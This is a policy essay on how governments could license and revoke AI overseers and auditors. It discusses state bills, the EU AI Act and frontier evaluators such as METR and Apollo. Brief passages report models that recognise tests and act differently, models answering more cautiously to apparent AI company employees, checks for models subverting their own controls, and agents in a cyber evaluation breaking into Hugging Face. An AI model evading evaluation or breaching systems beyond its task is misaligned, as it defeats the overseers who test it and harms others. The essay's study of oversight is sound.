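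When the FAA took back the final check on each finished Boeing plane, airlines continued to receive inspected aircraft. This is a useful precedent for an overseer that nobody can replace, because Boeing had no rival that could have taken over the inspections. However, the task was narrow, and Boeing's employees continued to do much of the other certification work on the FAA's behalf. The agency also already employed people who knew how to inspect aircraft.

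Governments considering AI overseers may not have staff who can test AI systems, and an agency without them can't take over at short notice when an overseer is removed. The agency could keep a small testing team for the few developers whose systems pose the greatest danger, and give the others a grace period to find a new overseer. Taxpayers would have to fund the team in years when no overseer failed, unless the agency charged developers a fee.

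### What a grace period costs

A grace period can leave clients under an overseer that the authority has just declared unfit. That overseer has little left to lose and may have trouble keeping its best staff. The EU's requirement of an immediate successor is a good solution when a successor exists. Otherwise, the authority has to supervise the clients more closely itself, as the Department of Education promised to do in 2016.

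Grace periods also affect which overseer clients choose in the first place. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $300,000 a year in fees and delays, but has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its license. A developer that cares only about money will prefer a careful overseer only if a revocation would cost it more than $6 million. Halting sales of its main product for several months might well cost that much, but paying a new overseer to repeat some tests probably would not. If switching overseers costs little, the developer will choose the lenient one, which is the outcome Ball wants to prevent.

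One option is to let clients keep operating but require a letter of credit or a retest. This penalizes the college or developer without interrupting service to students or users. It also penalizes innocent clients, some of whom will complain that they could not have known their overseer was careless. That complaint is fair when the failure was secret, as DigiNotar's was for six weeks, but weaker when the authority has published bad inspection results. An authority could give a shorter grace period to clients who joined after such a warning, which would discourage growth like that of BF Borgers while it was failing inspections.

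Another option is to give riskier clients less time, as the EU did in 2023. In the 40-client illustration, each client caused 0.2 units of harm a month under the failing overseer. Suppose instead that ten dangerous clients cause 0.5 units each and the other 30 cause 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.2. If rival overseers take them on in random order over 20 months, the total harm is still 80 units. It falls to 50 if the dangerous clients move first and rises to 110 if they move last.

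Rival overseers may well take the failed overseer's dangerous clients last, since simple clients are quicker to assess and less likely to damage a new overseer's reputation. A shorter deadline pushes risky clients to apply early but doesn't require rivals to accept them. If those clients still have no overseer by the deadline, the authority must either shut them down or extend the deadline for the clients it worries about most. The authority would do better to require rivals that want any of the failed overseer's clients to assess a share of the dangerous ones first.

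## What do AI laws and bills say about removing an overseer?

When an AI overseer loses its status under the European Union's AI Act, its clients can keep their certificates for several months if another overseer takes them on. California's SB 813 and the main bills in Ohio and New York have no such rule, even though Ohio's bill would make an overseer's approval very valuable to developers and New York's would require developers to hire an overseer. Of the four texts in the table, only SB 813 and the AI Act are law.

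| Text | Who can remove an overseer | Grounds | What happens to its clients | What a client loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Procedures due by January 2028, with six matters to consider | No rule | Little, since audits are voluntary |
| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney general | Five, each of which requires revocation | No rule | Probably a strong defense against lawsuits |
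| New York A. 11636 | A state office | Regulations due by July 2028 | No rule | The verifier it needs for a compulsory annual report |
| EU AI Act | A national authority, or the European Commission if the country fails to act | Failure to meet requirements or obligations | Certificates last nine months or more, under conditions | The right to sell certain high-risk systems |

### California's voluntary audits

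Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law creates a state designation for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies. In the text published by GovBuddy, the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must consider:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
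- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list does not include disruption to clients, so an agency that considered only these six matters would judge an IVO with 50 clients the same way as an IVO with one. But the list is only a minimum. The agency could add the effect on clients when it writes the procedures, or take it into account in practice.

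The law has no transition rule either. Nobody has to tell clients that their IVO has lost its designation, and there is no grace period.

For now, this omission matters little. No developer needs an IVO's audit to build or release AI in California. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision depends on the standard the auditor followed, not on whether the auditor still has its designation. So a developer could probably still show the court an audit by an IVO that had since lost its designation, though the other side would surely bring up why the IVO lost it.

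Terminating even the largest IVO's designation should therefore cause its clients little disruption. It may be harder for the agency, because designations have no fixed term. ACICS lost its recognition at a scheduled renewal, but in California the agency will have to open a case against an IVO on its own initiative.

The agency may also struggle to find grounds for revoking a license. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on the results of its audits. The law doesn't require the agency to recheck a sample of audits, as state inspectors did with the Joint Commission's hospitals.

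### How the immunity disappeared

SB 813 originally offered developers much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the developer and anyone else using the product could have cited the certificate as a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The committee called this "near total immunity."

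A certificate would have been very valuable, and a developer that lost one might have had trouble getting another. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation on five grounds, including significant harm from a product it had certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that revocation was the only penalty for a certifier, however serious the misconduct, and questioned whether the attorney general could monitor certifiers. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned about regulators whose only penalty is a drastic one.

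Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take good private standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor. The committee's staff worried that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

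Three advocacy groups added that a developer would stay immune even while the attorney general was taking steps to remove its certifier. Those steps could take a long time. The Department of Education, for example, took more than a year just to decide ACICS's last appeal.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome. By June 2026 the presumption had also been dropped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the amendment that made an audit merely relevant evidence, as it is in the final law. Critics of the immunity mostly wanted to protect victims, but dropping it also made an overseer much easier to remove.

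The 2026 debate was mostly about who should write the standards. An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting rules in different states. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission because it could update standards that would quickly become obsolete if legislators wrote them into law. The final version drops the commission and requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

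McNerney had also planned for SB 813 to work with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to set up a public registry of AI auditors. The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, and SB 813's removal procedures would have applied to an auditor's registration. The final law dropped that condition and applies the procedures to an IVO's designation. AB 1405 was then still before the Senate Appropriations Committee.

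A registry could make removals easier. Clients could look in one place for a new auditor, and the state could demote an IVO to an ordinary registered auditor, which might let it keep some of its work. Business groups opposed AB 1405 but agreed that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct. They also argued that the profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards of conduct.

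### How much should an approval be worth?

When an approval is worth more to developers, an overseer loses more if its license is revoked, but its clients lose more too. The earlier example with 40 clients can show both effects. It assumed that society lost 1 unit for each month a client had no overseer. Here that loss is *w*, which is 1 for an approval developers can't operate without and close to zero for one they hardly need.

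With this change, immediately revoking the 40-client overseer's license leads to a loss of 400 × *w*, while doing nothing still leads to a loss of 288, so revocation gives the smaller loss when *w* is below 0.72. An overseer now becomes too big to decertify at about 29 divided by *w* clients, compared with about 29 in the earlier example. Halving the worth of an approval therefore doubles that threshold.

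But clients also pay less for an approval that is worth less. Suppose the license is worth $20 million to the overseer when *w* is 1, and proportionally less when *w* is lower. As in the earlier example, careful testing costs an extra $2 million and the authority catches half of all careless overseers.

| Worth of an approval (*w*) | Cost of immediate revocation | Would the authority revoke? | Value of the license | Does the threat deter? |
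|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | Yes | $2 million | No, the overseer has too little to lose |
| 0.5 | 200 | Yes | $10 million | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | No | $20 million | No, the overseer expects leniency |

With these numbers, the threat works only when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.72. The inputs are invented, so the exact limits are meaningless, but it seems plausible that the threat works only in a middle range. SB 813 may well resemble the first row, where the state can easily remove an overseer that doesn't much mind being removed.

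In theory, a grace period removes the upper limit. If clients start moving to another overseer on the first day, none of them goes without one, so the loss no longer depends on how much an approval is worth. A transition rule therefore matters most in a law that makes approvals very valuable.

The calculation also treats a developer's loss as society's loss, which isn't always right. When a developer loses protection from lawsuits, the people its products injure can win compensation more easily. An authority that counted their gain would have less reason to avoid revoking the overseer's license. It would probably hear more from developers, though, since future victims don't yet know they will be injured.

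California could move from the first row to the last without amending SB 813. In July 2026, its legislature was considering two bills that would require companies offering companion chatbots to get an independent audit every year. If a later law required such audits to come from IVOs, an IVO losing its designation would matter a great deal to its clients, who would still have no grace period unless the agency or the legislature had added one.

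### Ohio's duty to revoke and its exception

Ohio's HB 628 would leave the attorney general less choice than California's law. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general "shall revoke" an IVO's license after determining that any of five things has happened:

- The plan the IVO submitted to get its license is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
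- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it verified causes material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent.

A mandatory rule is one answer to time inconsistency. Outsiders can check the ground about harm fairly easily, so the attorney general would find it hard to ignore. But that ground applies even if the IVO tested the AI model competently and was unlucky. Penalizing every miss could discourage overseers from investing in care, as in the model by Bova and colleagues.

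Mandatory revocation would also affect large overseers most often. Suppose each carefully verified model has a 1 percent chance of causing material harm in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of triggering revocation that year would be about 5 percent for an overseer with 5 models and about 33 percent for one with 40. The attorney general would have to revoke the larger overseer's license about once every three years, even if its work was excellent.

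The bill therefore needs an exception, and it has a broad one. If the attorney general decides that "the public interest so requires," they may let an IVO cure the problem before it loses its license. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, by Maisva (2026), an analyst for the Ohio legislature, puts this under the heading "Right to Cure," but the IVO has no right to it, because the attorney general can refuse.

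HB 628 doesn't define the public interest, set a deadline for the cure or limit how many chances an overseer can have. An overseer with most of the market could argue that so many developers depend on it that the public interest requires leniency, an argument that a small overseer that had failed equally badly could not make. The exception could therefore bring back the leniency toward large overseers that the words "shall revoke" were meant to rule out.

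A narrower exception could spare an overseer that had tested competently, but not one that was only inconvenient to remove. The state could handle that inconvenience with a grace period.

Clients have a lot at stake because of the bill's rule on lawsuits. If a verified model injures someone, the court must presume that the defendant is not liable, as long as the injury came from a risk the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. To overcome this, the injured person needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did something specific, such as acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or ignoring a correction it ordered, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. California's amended 2025 bill would have given developers much less protection, because ordinary contrary evidence was enough to overcome the presumption.

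The presumption applies if a licensed IVO had verified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's alleged injuries." This could mean the IVO must still be licensed when the injury happens. On that reading, revoking one license would end the presumption for all of that IVO's clients at once, at least for later injuries. They could keep selling their products, since verification is voluntary, but their risk in court would rise sharply until another IVO had verified them. An attorney general facing 40 worried developers would have good reason to find that the public interest required a cure.

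The phrase could also mean that an earlier verification still counts after the IVO loses its license. Revocation would then disrupt clients much less, but they would keep their legal protection while nobody monitored their products. A developer would also have little reason to avoid a careless overseer, contrary to what Ball wants. The bill would be better if it stated how long an old verification lasts and what a client has to do in the meantime.

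Ohio's HB 628 requires revocation of the whole license when a ground for revocation applies. It provides no suspension, fine or ban on new clients, although the attorney general could require other corrective action by rule. The licensing system could support a useful partial sanction, because the attorney general must name each risk an IVO may verify. If the bill allowed it, the state could take away an IVO's authority over cyberattacks, for example, and let it continue its other work.

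The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026. Those who testified in favor included Fathom, Gillian Hadfield and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. In late July, FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* showed that the bill had not passed the House. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it by then.

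### Compulsory audits in Illinois and New York

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models) starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which summarized the bill before the governor signed it, the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and disclose its own conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

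The committee's summary doesn't mention a state license for auditors, so Illinois may have none to revoke. A careless auditor could be sued or lose clients, but a developer that was happy with lenient audits would have no obvious reason to switch auditors.

New York's bill would start in the same way and add a license later. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on July 29, would require a large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. Through 2028, the developer could choose any verifier as long as neither company had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could use only verifiers that a state office had accredited.

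The office would have until July 1, 2028 to write regulations on accreditation, including when and how it could revoke a verifier's accreditation. It would then have six months to accredit enough verifiers for every large frontier developer. The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that the office might not accredit enough in time. If only two or three verifiers were accredited at the start of 2029, the office would find it hard to revoke any one's accreditation.

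However, a developer that had just received its annual report would have almost a year to find a new verifier without breaking the law. Developers would be in a worse position if their verifier lost accreditation halfway through a report. The bill has no rule for unfinished reports, or for finished ones that later prove unreliable.

A developer without a report could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general "may" sue for these penalties, and could decide not to sue a developer whose verifier had just lost its accreditation. This would be an informal grace period, but developers couldn't count on it.

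A federal proposal would go further than either state. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licenses or otherwise discipline them.

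That wording would leave room for milder penalties. The center would also evaluate AI systems itself, so it would already employ people who know how to test them. If it removed an overseer that nobody could replace, it might be able to do some of the overseer's work for a while, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it took back inspections from Boeing.

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

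The EU AI Act requires certain high-risk AI systems, such as AI components of some medical devices, to have a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. Developers of many other high-risk systems can assess their own systems. Notified bodies don't certify the general-purpose models behind chatbots, so the Act's rules for removing a notified body don't cover the evaluators that test frontier models.

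Each notified body answers to the national authority that designated it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 36*, if the authority suspects that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. If it confirms the failure, the authority must act, as Ohio's attorney general must, but it can choose to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation depending on how serious the failure is.

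A country might still want to protect a large notified body that employs many of its citizens. *Article 37* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the country to act, and if the country doesn't, the Commission can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation itself. This would probably be slow because the Commission has to follow a formal procedure, but it means an overseer can't rely on its own government alone to protect it.

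The rules for clients closely follow those for medical devices. After a withdrawal, a certificate stays valid for nine months, with possible extensions, if another notified body takes over immediately and the authority in the client's country confirms that the system poses "no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights."

Taken literally, the condition about risk would be almost impossible to meet, because the rule applies only to systems that the law classifies as high-risk. Authorities will presumably ask whether the system poses a new or unacceptable risk. But a cautious authority could still refuse to give its confirmation, and it may not be the authority that withdrew the designation. If the Netherlands removed a Dutch notified body, a German client would need confirmation from the German authority, so the Dutch authority could not promise that client a smooth transition.

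An authority that removes a notified body must assess the effect on certificates the body issued, and report to the Commission and the other countries within three months of notifying them of the removal. Reporting after the decision is sensible, because the authority has to plan for the disruption but doesn't have to treat it as an argument against removal.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, did not change these rules but created another way to remove an overseer from part of its work. It made the European Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of some high-risk systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, and it can withdraw that work "with immediate effect" from a body that does it inadequately.

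A body that lost this work would keep its designation and its other clients, so the Commission could use the power without disrupting the whole market. The developer would still pay for the assessment, but the Commission would choose who did it, which avoids much of the conflict of interest that Weil objects to. The Commission would also have to find a replacement itself, so it might hesitate if few bodies could do the job.

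Few, if any, notified bodies have a designation under the AI Act. EU countries were supposed to name their notifying authorities, which designate and supervise these bodies, by August 2025. By June 17, 2026, only nine of the 27 had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law. Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. If that is right, no medical device certifier has an AI Act designation to lose yet.

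Such delays have already led the EU to amend the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late arrival of national assessment systems and technical standards as reasons for the amendment, which postponed the rules for AI in medical devices to August 2, 2028. As with medical device certificates in 2023, a shortage of overseers contributed to a general delay before any authority had tried to remove a large overseer.

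Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can temporarily assess the AI in those products without a separate designation, if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. They must apply for an AI Act designation by January 28, 2028. Team-NB still expects bottlenecks as the August deadline approaches, because less than two years will remain to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Its members would benefit from more time, but they know how long the last round of designations took.

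A shortage of notified bodies would undermine the rule that protects clients after a withdrawal. A developer can keep its certificate only if another notified body agrees to take over, and a body with a long queue has little reason to accept more clients.

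## Would AI overseers be harder or easier to remove?

The organizations that test the most advanced AI models hold no license for this work, so governments have none to revoke. Developers invite them to test, agree on terms and can end the arrangement. If governments start licensing these organizations, a large tester would at first be hard to remove, because few others have the skill to replace it and a developer must trust the replacement with its secrets. But only a handful of developers would have to move to a new tester, so a government could plan each move.

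### Who tests the leading models

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

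OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe how long those two assessors will stay and what they will examine.

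| Evaluator | Developer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access |
| METR | OpenAI | Embedded, within an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's internal alignment tests |
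| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded, within an agreed scope |
| SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic | Also working as evaluators |

Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge gives evaluators no legal status. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

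Critics doubt that such arrangements provide meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's approach.

In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models. It temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic had a good safety reason to do this, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's permission still has more reason to fear annoying the developer than to fear a government.

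Evaluators would also differ in how much a license was worth to them. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing a client. Losing a license might hurt it mostly by damaging its reputation with donors. Accenture does many kinds of consulting, so an AI testing license would be a tiny part of its business. In the deterrence condition, *V* would be small for Accenture unless the scandal drove away its other customers.

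### What would make a removal harder

METR already works across much of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google and Meta took part in a single exercise, which is much less than having METR on site. But if METR were a licensed overseer with all four as clients and lost its license, most of the leading developers would need a new overseer at once.

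Few people could take over a removed overseer's work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, a standard by which a group of six is small. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo adds that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents would be as useless to them as none.

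AI overseers could hire a failed rival's staff, as audit firms did after Andersen's collapse. Hiring them would help most if managers had caused the failure and the testers were competent.

A replacement would also need time to learn how the developer works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses too much, for three reasons:

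- Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- Models may recognize a test and behave differently.

If Apollo is right, a new overseer has to understand the training process and the safeguards around it, not just run a standard set of tests on the finished product. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

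Before any of that, the developer has to decide whether a new overseer can keep its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year and ongoing advice from outside experts. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A new overseer without such defenses would have to build them first, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use security as an excuse for delay.

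These delays matter more than the number of clients, and they can make the threat of revocation not credible even for an overseer with only four clients. Suppose such an overseer fails, with the other numbers unchanged from the 40-client illustration. Leaving it in place for 36 months leads to a loss of 4 × 36 × 0.2 = 28.8. If rivals can take on one developer every six months, the four clients wait 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, so immediate revocation leads to a loss of 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60. If rivals can take on one every three months, the loss is 30, still slightly more than from leaving the overseer in place. At one every two months, the loss is 20, and the threat becomes credible.

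The government may also need the failing overseer's staff. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified on misaligned AI in the US Senate. Officials looking for someone to judge an evaluator's work would probably turn to its competitors, who would gain clients if it lost its license and may also be friends with its staff. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

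### What would make it easier

When the Department of Education removed ACICS, 237 colleges were affected. An AI authority could ask each leading developer in advance who would replace its overseer, check the answer and arrange security clearance for the replacement. Doing this for five developers would be quite manageable, although it would be tedious for 237.

OpenAI's arrangement also shows how several assessors can work at one developer. If one of the four lost its license, the other three would already know some of the company's systems and staff. They couldn't take over immediately, because each has its own scope. For example, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, while Apollo is investigating whether models subvert their controls. A developer would be better protected if at least two assessors covered each major risk. In the four-client example, that could nearly eliminate the wait.

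Government testers could take over if an overseer lost its license, much as the Federal Aviation Administration took back inspections from Boeing. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But replacing a private overseer takes more people than testing a few models alongside one. The title of an article in the newsletter Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, suggests that not everyone trusted government testing in April 2026.

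### How long is 18 months in AI?

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, measured mostly on software tasks. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months.

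| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grace period for certificates, without extensions | 9 | 2.5 | About 6 times |
| Time between annual audits | 12 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| US grace period for colleges | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| Time a failing overseer stays in the illustration | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times |

In November, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for 18 months, they would reach about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. A model that can work 32 times as long isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous, and the trend may not continue, or it may speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

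A college's courses change little over its 18 months, but an AI developer will probably replace its best model several times in that period. If the old overseer's approval covers the new models, nobody competent will have checked them. If it covers only the models the overseer tested, the developer can keep selling those but can't release anything better.

An 18-month ban on new releases could ruin a leading developer. Its competitors would be five doublings ahead, and its customers would have little reason to wait. Even a three-month ban would hurt it. The developer may have done nothing wrong except choose an overseer that later failed, and it would have a strong case for an extension or an exception.

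The ban might not protect the public very well either. A developer could keep training stronger models and using them internally, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict training and internal use too, which would hurt the developer even more.

Rapid progress also increases the harm from leaving a failing overseer in place. Suppose that in the four-client example the monthly harm doubles at the start of each year, whether clients have a failing overseer or none. Doing nothing for three years then causes 67.2 units of harm instead of 28.8. If rivals take on one client every three months, revocation still causes only 30, because every client has moved within a year, before the harm first doubles. The authority would now revoke. If rivals take on one client every six months, revocation causes 78, and the authority would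 still not revoke. Fast progress therefore makes the threat more credible only where replacements are ready fairly soon.

A grace period for AI developers should probably be limited by model as well as by time. Models already in use could keep their approval for, say, a year, but any significantly more capable model would need a check by another overseer or a government institute before release or heavy internal use. The authority could then concentrate its scarce testers on the new models.

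The removal procedure has to be quick too. ACICS kept its recognition for more than a year while its last appeal was pending. At the rate of AI progress METR has measured, an AI overseer that won the same delay would, by the end of it, be judging models able to handle tasks ten times as long as at the start. A power to suspend the overseer from testing new models during an appeal would limit the damage without ending its license.

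### Could anyone prove that an overseer had failed?

The audit firm BF Borgers copied old audit papers and invented meetings, and the certificate authority DigiNotar hid a break-in. Both failures were clear without a theory of good auditing or cryptography. An AI overseer could similarly report tests it never ran, conceal a payment from a client or leak a model. An authority could revoke its license for any of these offenses without settling a scientific dispute.

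Poor judgment would be much harder to prove, because there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Krywko describes a disagreement between Chiodo and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt isn't convinced that having humans review random interactions is the answer, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An overseer that skipped such sampling and missed a danger could cite Steinhardt's view in its defense.

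Repeating the overseer's tests might not settle whether it is failing. Transluce found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. A second evaluator could therefore get a different result from the same model even if neither evaluator made a mistake.

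Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a licensed overseer had placed them below the threshold, METR's opinion would hardly have proved negligence.

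Much of the evidence behind an AI overseer's work belongs to its client. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An authority reviewing METR's work would need the unredacted version. ACICS won its lawsuit because the Department of Education had not considered relevant documents, and an AI overseer could make the same complaint if the authority never saw the redacted evidence.

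An overseer can also miss a danger through no fault of its own. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even a careful overseer could have missed it if it had access only to the finished model.

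Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial solution because it gives Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo has already done. OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If every overseer recorded such limits before anything went wrong, an authority could later tell more easily whether the overseer had been careless or the developer had withheld what the overseer needed.

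Error rates won't help an authority much in deciding whether to revoke a license while there are so few developers. Suppose a careful overseer misses 10 percent of serious problems and a careless one misses 40 percent. If the authority finds five serious problems and revokes the license when the overseer missed at least two, it would remove a careful overseer about 8 percent of the time and keep a careless one about 34 percent of the time. State inspectors could judge the Joint Commission on 35 deficient hospitals in 2002 alone. An AI authority may wait years for that many comparable cases, and by then the overseer will have changed its methods.

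For now, the most workable grounds for revocation are probably dishonesty, hidden conflicts of interest, weak security and failure to follow the overseer's own published methods. Relying on these grounds would let some incompetent overseers keep their licenses. The authority could add a minimum set of tests and tighten it as evaluators learn which ones work.

### What the proposals say about a failing evaluator

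In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic, which he runs, published a framework at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also set up a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

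If an authority rated evaluators and assigned models to them, it could sanction a careless evaluator without revoking its license, by lowering its rating and assigning it fewer or less dangerous models. The evaluator would then be smaller if the authority later revoked its license. The authority could also immediately reassign a removed evaluator's clients to others, but only to those with free staff.

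OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's document specifies the limits on state law far more fully than the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess developers. Most of what the system needs doesn't exist yet, and an authority can hardly decide whether an assessor has failed before someone has defined what the assessor must do.

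Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting government agencies "and/or third-party organizations they license" to do the testing. Agencies could block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

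A license implies that the government could take it away. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions, but Stanton's account of the five principles includes no such process for removing an evaluator. The same protections would make sense for evaluators, particularly since an administration could otherwise punish those whose findings it disliked.

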